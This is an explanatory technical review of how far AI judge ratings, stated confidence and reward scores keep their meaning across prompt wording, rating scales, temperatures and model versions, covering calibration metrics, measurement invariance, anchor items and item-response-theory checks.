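# Stability of numerical ratings and confidence scores produced by AI models across contexts and training

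## What a model's score measures and how its meaning can change

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can rate another model's answer 8 out of 10 or say they are 90% sure of their own. During training, a separate model scores each candidate response, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. A company might rank two products by their average rating, and a pipeline might send every answer below 80% confidence to a human. Such uses only work if an 8 in June stands for roughly the same quality as an 8 in March. The meaning of a score can change without any visible sign, because the output is still a number in the expected range.

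Schools and psychologists met this difficulty long ago, with human examiners and questionnaires, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### Four kinds of number

A judge is a language model used to rate or compare outputs. Its rating is the number it gives an item on a scale stated in its prompt, usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes using ratings to pick the best of several answers to a question, to route a request to the most suitable model, and to combine the outputs of several "teacher" models into training material for another. Ratings also feed product dashboards. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes teams that get an alert whenever the rolling average of a judge's scores drifts down.

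Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase in which a model reports how likely its answer is to be right ("I am 80% sure"). A second kind of confidence comes from the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it generates text one token at a time. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens in the answer.

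Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's stated confidence can be reliable when its token probabilities are badly miscalibrated, and vice versa. Users and downstream automated agents get only the generated text, so they rely on stated confidence. Token probabilities are useful to researchers, training procedures and systems with direct access to them, such as systems that withhold low-confidence answers.

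The fourth number is the score from a reward model, which learns, usually from human preferences, to give each response a single score for use in training or selection. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to score the preferred one higher. In the standard setup, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Scores of 8 and 6 give the first response about an 88% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 108 and 106. Since the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

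Different kinds of scores therefore keep their meaning in different ways. A confidence of "90%" can be checked by counting how many of the answers given that rating were right. If nine in ten were right in both March and June, "90%" meant the same thing both times. A grade of "8 out of 10" doesn't predict a frequency, so it has to be checked against a reference, such as marks from human examiners. It keeps its meaning if an answer of a given quality would get an 8 on both occasions. For reward scores, the gap between two scores for the same prompt has a meaning that can be preserved, but a single score of 8 does not.

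### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual illustration: if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, it gets 80 right. For ratings, which are not probabilities, calibration means agreement with a reference scale.

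The common summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into M bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in a bin that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right. On the other 40, it gives 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

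ECE has two well-known weaknesses. Its value depends on how the bins are drawn, and a model can bring it close to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model above got 72 of 100 answers right. If it had stated 72% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to game. Lower is better, and the original model scores 0.198, compared with 0.202 for one that always states 72% confidence.

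The flat 72% lacks discrimination, which is a score's ability to separate right from wrong, or good from bad, whatever its absolute level. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5. With each tie counted as half, the original model in the example reaches 0.62 and the flat 72% gets 0.5.

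Real systems have somewhat higher AUROCs than 0.62, but filtering their answers by confidence can still discard many valid ones. For factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most published values between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulates a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Using that signal to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the valid answers.

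Raising every confidence score by the same amount changes calibration but not discrimination as measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and the paper aims to compare signals fairly. AUROC is a sensible measure for choosing a signal, but it doesn't detect the changes in scale that can break a fixed rule like "below 80%, ask a human".

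### Rank correlation and repeat noise

Ratings seldom come with a right-or-wrong label, so researchers often compare how two sets of scores rank the same items. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both measures ignore how high or low the scores are overall.

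AI judges can differ widely in leniency even when their scores correlate about equally well with human marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. Yet every judge's Pearson correlation with the human marks fell between .47 and .56, so anyone choosing among the judges by correlation would have thought them nearly interchangeable. Pearson correlation does not change when all of a judge's marks shift up or down by the same amount.

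A model can also give the same item different scores under the same conditions, which is called repeat noise. Much of this noise comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings per response from each of 12 judges at temperature 0.7. For the most consistent judges, 70–80% of ratings matched the judge's most frequent rating for that response, compared with 40–50% for the least consistent.

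Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but studies disagree on how much. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found much less consistency when it reran a fixed version of GPT-4.1 as a judge at temperature zero, using 500 prompts with the same two answers to each prompt every time. The average score moved by about one point out of 100, but the result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts.

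The task probably explains a good part of the disagreement. Yorke's changes were concentrated among near-ties. On a rerun, 43.4% of prompts with no preference either way flipped, compared with about 5% of those with a strong preference. Judges that returned only a verdict, without reasoning first, flipped on 2–7% of prompts. Consistency also varied by task in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), where 91–97% of structured questions got identical marks in five runs, even at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8. For essays marked out of 20, only about 10% of marks were identical across runs at temperature zero.

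Repeat noise, the variation between identical runs, is the baseline for every other comparison. If a judge disagrees with itself on a fifth of cases, a new prompt that changes a fifth of the verdicts has no demonstrated effect. Repeat noise can be large. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers from their abstracts three times, and the rank correlation between pairs of runs averaged only 0.363.

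A low noise floor doesn't prove that a judge's scores are good. On the physics essays, the judge reproduced its own ranking fairly well, but its rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero. Averaging repeated calls reduces noise but not bias.

### Same quality, same score

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, has an exact version of the idea that a score should mean the same thing everywhere. It is called measurement invariance: given an item's true quality, the score does not depend on the group or condition. Write X for the score, ξ for the true quality and c for the condition. Then for every quality level y,

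F(X | ξ = y, c) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. Once one knows the true quality, learning the condition adds nothing. The definition is William Meredith's, from 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it to argue against reading a language model's results on human personality tests as human traits. There the model sits the test. For a judge the roles turn round: the model is the examiner, and the conditions are the prompt wording, the scale, or the version of the model.

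Full invariance covers the whole distribution of scores, so a judge violates it if its repeated scores become more spread out, even if their average stays the same. Weaker forms are easier to define with a linear model of the score, X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the item's quality and ε is noise. The intercept α is the expected score of an item of average quality (taking that average as zero), and the loading λ is the number of points the expected score rises per unit of quality. Metric invariance requires equal loadings across conditions. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and only then does the same score represent the same level of what is measured, as *Exploring the Accuracy and Consistency of a School Readiness Assessment Tool* states for tests of preschool children. A fixed pass mark therefore requires scalar invariance. A judge that becomes one point harsher on everything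 violates scalar invariance but keeps metric invariance.

### What can move inside a scorer

A judge usually weighs several qualities at once, and a single loading cannot represent that. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, who devised their formula to compare successive versions of a judge, write the score of an item x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

The list z(x) contains the judge's assessments of x on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and w·z(x) is the weighted sum. The offset b raises or lowers that sum by the same amount for every x, and the increasing function g converts the result into a number on the scale. Three things can change, and each has a different observable effect.

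If only b changes, every item moves by the same amount before g converts it, and the order of items stays the same. This origin shift is easy to repair because an increasing function, in the simplest case "subtract one", converts the old scores exactly into the new ones.

A change in w does more damage because it can change the order of the answers, and no rescaling of the old scores can undo that. Suppose soundness has a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3. An answer with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty totals 6.8, and an answer with 5 and 8 totals 5.9. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the totals become 5.6 and 6.8, which is an order change. Rescaling fails because answers that used to tie can now get different scores. An answer with 6 on both criteria and an answer with 7.5 for soundness and 2.5 for novelty both totalled 6 under the old weights, but they total 6 and 4.5 under the new ones.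 A table converting old scores into new ones would therefore need two different entries for an old score of 6.

Zhang and Yang prove the general result. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old, a single increasing function converts all the old scores: undo the old g, subtract the old offset, multiply, add the new offset and apply the new g. If the new weights point in any other direction, some change in an item's profile raises the old weighted sum and lowers the new one. Two items that differ in that way swap places. (The proof assumes that the items are varied enough for such pairs to exist. The one exception is a judge whose weights have exactly reversed, which turns the whole ranking upside down.)

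The last possibility is that g flattens. A strictly increasing g keeps the order in principle, but most judges answer in whole numbers. If sums that used to spread from 4 to 9 now land between 6.6 and 7.4, the judge prints 7 every time. This is resolution loss, in which scores bunch on a few values and stop separating good items from bad. Recalibration can't help, because there is no way to tell from identical scores which item was better.

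Many judge models always show a mild form of this. Girrbach and colleagues took pairs of answers in which GPT-4 preferred one, and had Llama 70B rate each answer separately from 1 to 5. The preferred answer scored higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so over 40% of the pairs were ties.

Real changes can mix the three kinds. For example, an origin shift can cause some resolution loss when a judge becomes more lenient and its best items tie at the top of the scale. No one can observe z(x) directly. Scores can show that the order changed, but not which criterion's weight changed.

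### Six answers and three new judges

An invented example shows how the three changes look from outside. An old judge gives six answers scores of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an answer needs 7 to pass. Three possible replacement judges score the same six answers.

| | Old judge | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Answer 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Answer 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
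| Answer 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Answer 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Number passing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Which pass | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | all |

Judge A's scores show an origin shift. The mean drops by one point, and answer 4 now fails. Lowering the pass mark to 6 restores the original pass/fail results.

In practice, correcting a shift in origin rarely fixes the scores completely. One of Sunkavalli's judges marked essays 148 points lower than the human examiners on average, and this shift caused most of the problem, but not all of it. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human mark but failed on the judge's. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct the average difference cut that to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed on the judge's mark and failed on the human one.

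Judge B gives the same six scores as the old judge, so the histogram and mean are identical, and it passes the same number of answers. But answer 3 now passes and answer 4 fails. Four of the 15 pairs of answers have swapped order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.47, and the Spearman correlation is 0.66. Only an answer-by-answer comparison shows these changes, because upward and downward moves cancel in the mean. They also mostly cancelled in Yorke's rerun, where 105 prompts changed outcome between the first two runs, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other.

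Yorke's judge had not changed at all, though, so the old judge has to score the six answers a second time before anyone calls judge B's pattern an order change. If four pairs switch order between the old judge's two scorings, judge B's pattern is not evidence of a change.

Judge C illustrates resolution loss. It now gives every answer the same passing score, so its rank correlation with the old judge is undefined. On a dashboard, this would look like slight leniency, because the mean is half a point higher than the old judge's.

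### Why fixed items help

The example works because the six answers stay the same. On a live product, users ask new questions and the product gives new answers, so when the average rating falls, the average alone doesn't show whether the answers got worse or the judge changed.

An anchor is a fixed item, often with a frozen human label, that the current judge scores again to check whether the scorer has changed. Li uses a set of items and human marks that the team sets aside before monitoring begins. Product changes cannot affect these items, and nobody revises the marks. Because x stays the same, a lasting change in s(x) beyond repeat noise must come from the scorer rather than the product, and Li bases a sequential test on this. The scorer here includes the judge's model, prompt and settings, and an anchor alone cannot show which of these changed.

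The old scores are enough to detect a change. A change can be an improvement, so the human labels are used to check whether the new judge has moved towards the human standard or away from it.

The choice of anchors determines which changes a team can detect. Answer 5 drops from 8 to 7 under both judge A and judge C, so a team with only that anchor could not tell a slightly harsher judge from one that gives everything a 7. Adding answer 1 would distinguish them, because judge A gives it a 3 and judge C gives it a 7. Judge B still ranks answer 5 above answer 1, as the old judge did, and the team would need an anchor near the pass mark, such as answer 3, to see that judge B passes an answer the old judge failed.

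## Judge ratings under reworded prompts and different scales

It is easy to correct a typo in a judge's prompt, switch its scale from 1–5 to 1–10 or add a sample answer while still using the same model to rate the same kind of answers. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that when they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial advice assistant, its scores for unrelated answers changed.

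If a rating depended only on the answer, it would scale proportionally, so 4 out of 5 would become 8 out of 10 or 80 out of 100. Several experiments have held the model and the answers fixed to measure how far AI judges' ratings depart from this.

### The same answers on three scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six standard test sets covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chat answers. The models could use fractions on every scale, so a wider range did not by itself allow finer ratings.

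The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In terms of variances it is

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V(items) is how much the items differ from one another, V(raters) is how much the raters' average scores differ, and V(residual) is the remaining variation. The ICC is 1 when the raters give identical scores. Unlike the Pearson correlation, it falls with an origin shift. In the six-answer example, judge A marked every answer one point below the old judge, so the ICC between them is 3.5 / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.875.

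To compare each judge's scores across scales, the researchers converted them to a 0-to-1 range. The scores from the three scales agreed well on moral choices and toxicity, with average ICCs of 0.958 and 0.949. The average was lower, at 0.740, on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, where individual judges ranged from 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.479 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of this disagreement is random variation that would appear even if the same scale were used twice.

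Twelve graduate students then rated 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales. The table compares the six judges' average with the human raters' average and gives each panel's internal reliability.

| ICC | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with all 12 people | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Judges with the six women | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| Judges with the six men | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
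| Within the judge panel | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Within the human panel | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |

Agreement between judges and people was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. The judges probably did not cause the lower agreement on 0–10. The lower rows show that they agreed with one another slightly more on that scale than on the others, while the six men agreed with one another much less (0.836, compared with 0.904 on 0–5). Six people are too few to support conclusions about gender, but their ratings could have changed the overall agreement figure.

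The ranking of the scales also varied, with 0–10 best for MT-Bench and 0–100 best for sentence similarity. When Li, Zhao and colleagues reran two of the judges at four temperatures, 0–5 was best or tied for best in six of the eight combinations, and 0–10 was worst in five. On this evidence 0–5 is a sensible default, though a team with its own human-marked examples should still test the alternatives.

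*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026), a larger comparison, found that judges came closer to human ratings when they used finer scales. It tested ten recent models with every combination of three prompt lengths and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). The models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and 15 rated each toxicity sentence, all on the 1 to 7 scale. After conversion to that scale, the models' ratings differed from the human average by 0.44 points on a typical sentence when they used 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and by 0.55 when they used the two coarser scales.

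Rounding probably explains part of that gap. If people average 3.4 for a sentence, a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 will miss by at least 0.4, while a judge on 0–100 can get much closer. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removes this advantage, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Zeros, midpoints and round numbers

The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems in the October comparison. Adding 4 converts its ratings to the 1-to-7 scale. This works for sentiment, because 0 on the first scale and 4 on the second both mean neutral. Toxicity has no neutral midpoint. A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 probably means "no toxicity", but the conversion turns that into a 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as moderately toxic.

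Judges on the −3 to 3 scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Changing only the scale moved a toxicity judge's average by as much as 0.93 points, but the typical effect was 0.19 points for toxicity and 0.06 for sentiment. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale lowers the typical toxicity effect to 0.07. Longer prompts that described what each number meant also reduced the problem.

Stranger ranges produce bigger errors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, a study from November 2026, had GPT-5-mini judge identical answers on thirteen ranges, from ordinary ones such as 0–5 and 0–100 to oddities such as 0.74–1.48. They converted every score to a common 0–100 scale with the usual formula:

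converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Across the twelve other ranges, 14.2% of ratings differed from the same answer's converted 0–5 rating by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The range 0.74–1.48 was the worst, with 24.0% of ratings off by more than 10 points. The average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 97.4 on 0–5 to 88.3 on a range of 0.3–0.7. On average, 19.9% of ratings moved by more than 10 points on tasks that called for an overall judgement of quality, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

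A follow-up experiment traced the largest errors to the judge giving a familiar "top" number even when it was not the top of the scale. The experiment used 0–100 as the reference and varied the ends of the range. With a range of 6–7, 16.0% of ratings were off by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% for 6.2–7.2, which is just as wide. On 0–5, the judge gave the full 5 in 78.9% of cases. On 6.2–7.2, its most common score was 7.0, in 58.5% of cases, and the formula converts 7.0 to 80. An odd maximum does no harm if it is close to a familiar number. On 1.3–2.04, the judge often gave 2.0, which converts to about 95, and only 12.1% of ratings were off by more than 10 points.

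Much of this looks like a conversion error rather than a change in how the judge evaluated the answers. If the same answers got 7.0 on one range and 5 on the other, a table matching those scores would correct it. Kim and colleagues tried a simpler fix, telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. On a set of maths problems, this cut the share of large errors on the 6.2–7.2 range from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it cut the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because an excellent open-ended answer is harder to recognise than a fully correct maths answer. Listing all the permitted scores helped less.

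Judges differ widely in how much their ratings change with the scale. Kim and colleagues had seventeen judges rate answers to science and maths questions on scales of 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. Ratings moved by more than 10 points on 5.3% of answers for Qwen3.7-Plus and on 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were generally steadier, with exceptions such as Qwen3, whose 8-billion-parameter version was steadier than its 32-billion-parameter one. Gemma 3 4B separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.875, yet 88.0% of its ratings moved by more than 10 points. The language of the instructions also affects ratings. When GPT-5-mini judged English coding answers with a Korean prompt, its share of large errors on the 0.74–1.48 scale rose from 19.4% to 47.4%.

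### Rubrics, labels and sample answers

A judge's prompt usually contains a rubric, which describes what earns each score. Li, Dou and colleagues kept the 1–5 scale but changed how the prompt presented it. They listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and they replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. In another version, they added a sample answer worth full marks. Five judges rated answers from four benchmarks at temperature 0. The table gives the share of ratings that changed on the largest benchmark, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 answers.

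| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Sample answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Most changes were small. When the reversed rubric changed one of GPT-4o's ratings, the rating moved by about 1.2 points on average. The percentages also include any ratings that would have changed if the same prompt had been run again at temperature 0. For GPT-4o, this repeat noise is very unlikely to exceed the 16.5% in the Roman numeral row, so it cannot explain the 45.5% for the sample answer, but it could explain a good part of the other percentages.

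Adding the full-mark sample answer changed GPT-4o's ratings the most, but it also brought them closer to human marks. With sample answers worth 1 to 4, however, three of the judges gave ratings that clustered around the sample's score. This is consistent with the problem with the financial assistant, where the added example was worth 4.

Many ratings can change with little harm to the ranking. When the rating scale used Roman numerals, Qwen3-32B changed 51.9% of its ratings on MT-Bench, but its rank correlation with reference scores from GPT-4.1 only went from 0.696 to 0.716. This would have made little difference to a team using the judge to rank answers, though a team with a fixed pass mark might have had to reset it.

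Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as a reversed rubric or letter grades, and avoiding random order, but their results support this only weakly. The gains in correlation were mostly a few hundredths and depended on the judge. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human marks on BiGGen Bench improved most with random order, from 0.567 to 0.595. Their advice to include a full-mark sample answer is better supported, since including one gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on both benchmarks where they tested it.

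The choice of prompt and scale can also change which judge ranks highest. In the comparison by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, GLM-5.3 agreed with people better than any other model in four of the twelve toxicity designs but came ninth out of ten in two others. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. The judges were all close to the human ratings, with an average bias of 0.11 points, so small differences could reorder them. Averaging the ratings of three different models cut the typical deviation by more than a third, and is probably a better use of effort than looking for the best one.

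### Why repeatable verdicts can still depend on the prompt

By comparison, judges appear very consistent when the same prompt is repeated unchanged. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) ran every combination of 12 models and three prompts five times at temperature 0 on 534 items. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, for example on whether an answer was harmful. Even the least consistent combination had 95.54% agreement across its runs.

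That figure is about identical inputs. The score of an answer x under prompt p can be written as

s = q(x) + aₚ + dₚ(x) + ε

where q(x) is what the judge makes of the answer under any prompt, aₚ is an amount that prompt p adds to every score, dₚ(x) is an effect of the prompt on this particular answer, and ε is repeat noise. Running one prompt five times keeps aₚ and dₚ(x) the same each time, so the comparison can only reveal ε. Suppose ε is zero and a new wording takes one point off every rating. Both prompts would then agree with themselves 100% of the time, and they would never agree with each other.

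Biskupski and Kleber also found that the three prompts were about equally repeatable, within 0.37 percentage points. The accuracy results show that the prompts still did not always produce the same verdicts. GPT-4o was most accurate with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, while most of the smaller models did better with simpler prompts. Biskupski and Kleber list rephrased inputs as future work.

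Yes-or-no verdicts also hide changes in a judge's assessment. If the assessment shifts from "clearly harmful" to "somewhat harmful", the rating drops but the verdict stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw a related effect when their judges marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Changing only the length of the prompt flipped 2.5% of verdicts on average, hardly more than the 2.0% that flipped when only the model's reasoning effort changed. But longer prompts made the judges consistently stricter, which random noise would not do. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

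A test of a new judge prompt has to compare its ratings with the old prompt's ratings on the same answers, using the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt as the baseline.

### A model from exam scoring

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use item response theory to examine what kind of change occurred in the ratings, which a count of changed ratings doesn't show. This method from educational testing estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions together, from the answers alone. In their version, the text to be rated replaces the student, and each wording of the prompt replaces a question.

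They gave each judge four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate". They then fitted the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 for ordered grades. It gives the probability that text j gets a rating of at least k under prompt version p:

P(Yₚⱼ ≥ k | θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

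Here θⱼ is the quality of the text, which is the same for all four versions. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which a rating of k or more has a 50% probability. The discrimination αₚ controls how sharply that probability rises around the threshold.

The formula can be derived by treating the judge's impression of the text as θⱼ plus random noise. The thresholds divide the range of possible impressions into bands, one for each rating. If the noise has a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) and a spread proportional to 1/αₚ, the chance that the impression exceeds threshold k is the expression above. The chance of a rating of exactly k is the chance of at least k minus the chance of at least k + 1.

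For example, suppose a text has θ = 0.5 and a prompt has α = 2, with thresholds of 0 for a rating of 3 and 1 for a rating of 4. The chance of at least 3 is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and the chance of at least 4 is 27%, so the chance of exactly 3 is 46%. A rewording that raises both thresholds by 0.5 makes the prompt harsher without changing the text's quality. The chance of at least 3 then falls to 50% and the chance of at least 4 to 12%.

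This model represents two of the three kinds of change described earlier well. An origin shift moves all the thresholds in the same direction. Resolution loss moves the thresholds out to where few texts lie, so most texts fall in one band. The model represents an order change poorly because it includes only one kind of quality, which determines the ranking of texts under every prompt version, apart from noise. If a new wording makes the judge give style more weight than accuracy, that change appears in the model only as a lower α.

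The quality scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every θ and β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choi and colleagues therefore assume that qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their fitting procedure then gives each text an estimated quality and a margin of uncertainty.

### Two checks before comparing a judge with people

The first phase of Choi and colleagues' method needs no human marks. One of its two measures, prompt consistency (C_V), is based on how much texts with the same rating vary in quality, and whether that variation stays similar when the prompt is reworded. For each of four prompt versions, Choi and colleagues calculate the variance of θ (text quality) among the texts rated 1, among those rated 2 and so on, then average these variances. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean, and values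 below 0.10 are acceptable. For example, averages of 0.20, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.21 give a C_V of about 0.06, so the judge passes. If the last average were 0.30, C_V would be about 0.2 and the judge would fail.

C_V does not detect a uniform shift in scores, which matters when the pass mark is fixed. If typos make a judge score every text one point lower, the texts that used to get a 4 now all get a 3. Each group still contains the same texts, so the variances and C_V stay the same. The shift would be obvious in the fitted thresholds, so anyone using this method to protect a pass mark should compare those too.

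The other measure is marginal reliability:

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean σ²)

Var(θ̂) is the variance of the estimated qualities across texts, and mean σ² is the average squared uncertainty of those estimates. A ρ of 0.7, the conventional minimum in psychological testing, means that 70% of the variance reflects differences between texts and 30% is measurement error. A judge with a high ρ can still be wrong, because all four ratings of a text come from one model with nearly the same prompt, and a mistake the model makes every time counts as part of the text's quality.

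Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at temperature 0 on summaries, dialogue, general chat answers and images. None passed both checks on every criterion. The weakest results came from judging whether dialogue responses in the TopicalChat dataset were understandable. There ρ ranged from 0.34 to 0.53, so for the worst judge only about a third of the variance reflected real differences. Perhaps almost all the responses were understandable, which would leave the judges with few differences to detect. The yes-or-no scale cannot be the whole reason, because "groundedness" on the same dataset was also yes-or-no and its ρ was 0.70–0.73.

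One of these judges, Qwen3-30B, had a C_V of only 0.03 for understandability, so the wording barely affected its ratings, but it still told the responses apart poorly. Image judges separated images well under any one prompt (ρ between 0.80 and 0.96) but used the scale differently when the wording changed (C_V from 0.16 to 1.32). Results were best overall for summaries, although four of the seven judges had a ρ between 0.55 and 0.66 on factual consistency.

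The checks by Choi and colleagues cover only typos, line breaks and synonyms. They treat a prompt with a reordered rubric as a new instrument that must be checked separately, so a judge can pass and still give different ratings under the changes that Li, Dou and colleagues tried.

### Comparing the judge's scale with people's

The second phase is meant for judges that pass the first, and it tests whether they use the scale as people do. One measure is the difference in median quality between the texts a judge gives the highest rating and those it gives the lowest, divided by the same difference for human raters. A ratio of 1 means that the judge and the human raters spread their ratings over a similar range of quality. Nearly all the judges had ratios above 1, which Choi and colleagues interpret as insensitivity, meaning that texts have to differ more before the judge gives them different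 ratings. The ratios were close to human for the overall coherence of chat answers, between 1.03 and 1.48, but reached 4.40 for the visual quality of edited images.

The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount the judge's quality estimates would have to move to match the distribution of the human ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that a large distance with a ratio near 1 points to a judge that is too lenient or too strict. However, if the judge's ratings and the human ratings are fitted separately, each set of quality estimates has a mean of about 0 by assumption, and general leniency shows up in the thresholds instead of the distance.

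The researchers also grouped items by human score and plotted each judge's median quality estimate for each group, which was more informative than either number. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimate rose with the human score, though at different rates. For edited images, some judges' estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose, apparently because those judges were responding to something other than what people meant by quality.

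### Which remedy fits which failure

A high C_V calls for clearer instructions. On TopicalChat, Choi and colleagues replaced one-line definitions with detailed descriptions of what should lower or raise a score. Averages in their conference slides show that C_V fell for all seven judges, though the drop ranged from large for GPT-4o (0.23 to 0.12) to negligible for Llama 4 Scout (0.29 to 0.28). Asking the judge to reason before rating had mixed effects, lowering C_V further for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.16 to 0.06, but raising it for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.15 to 0.33.

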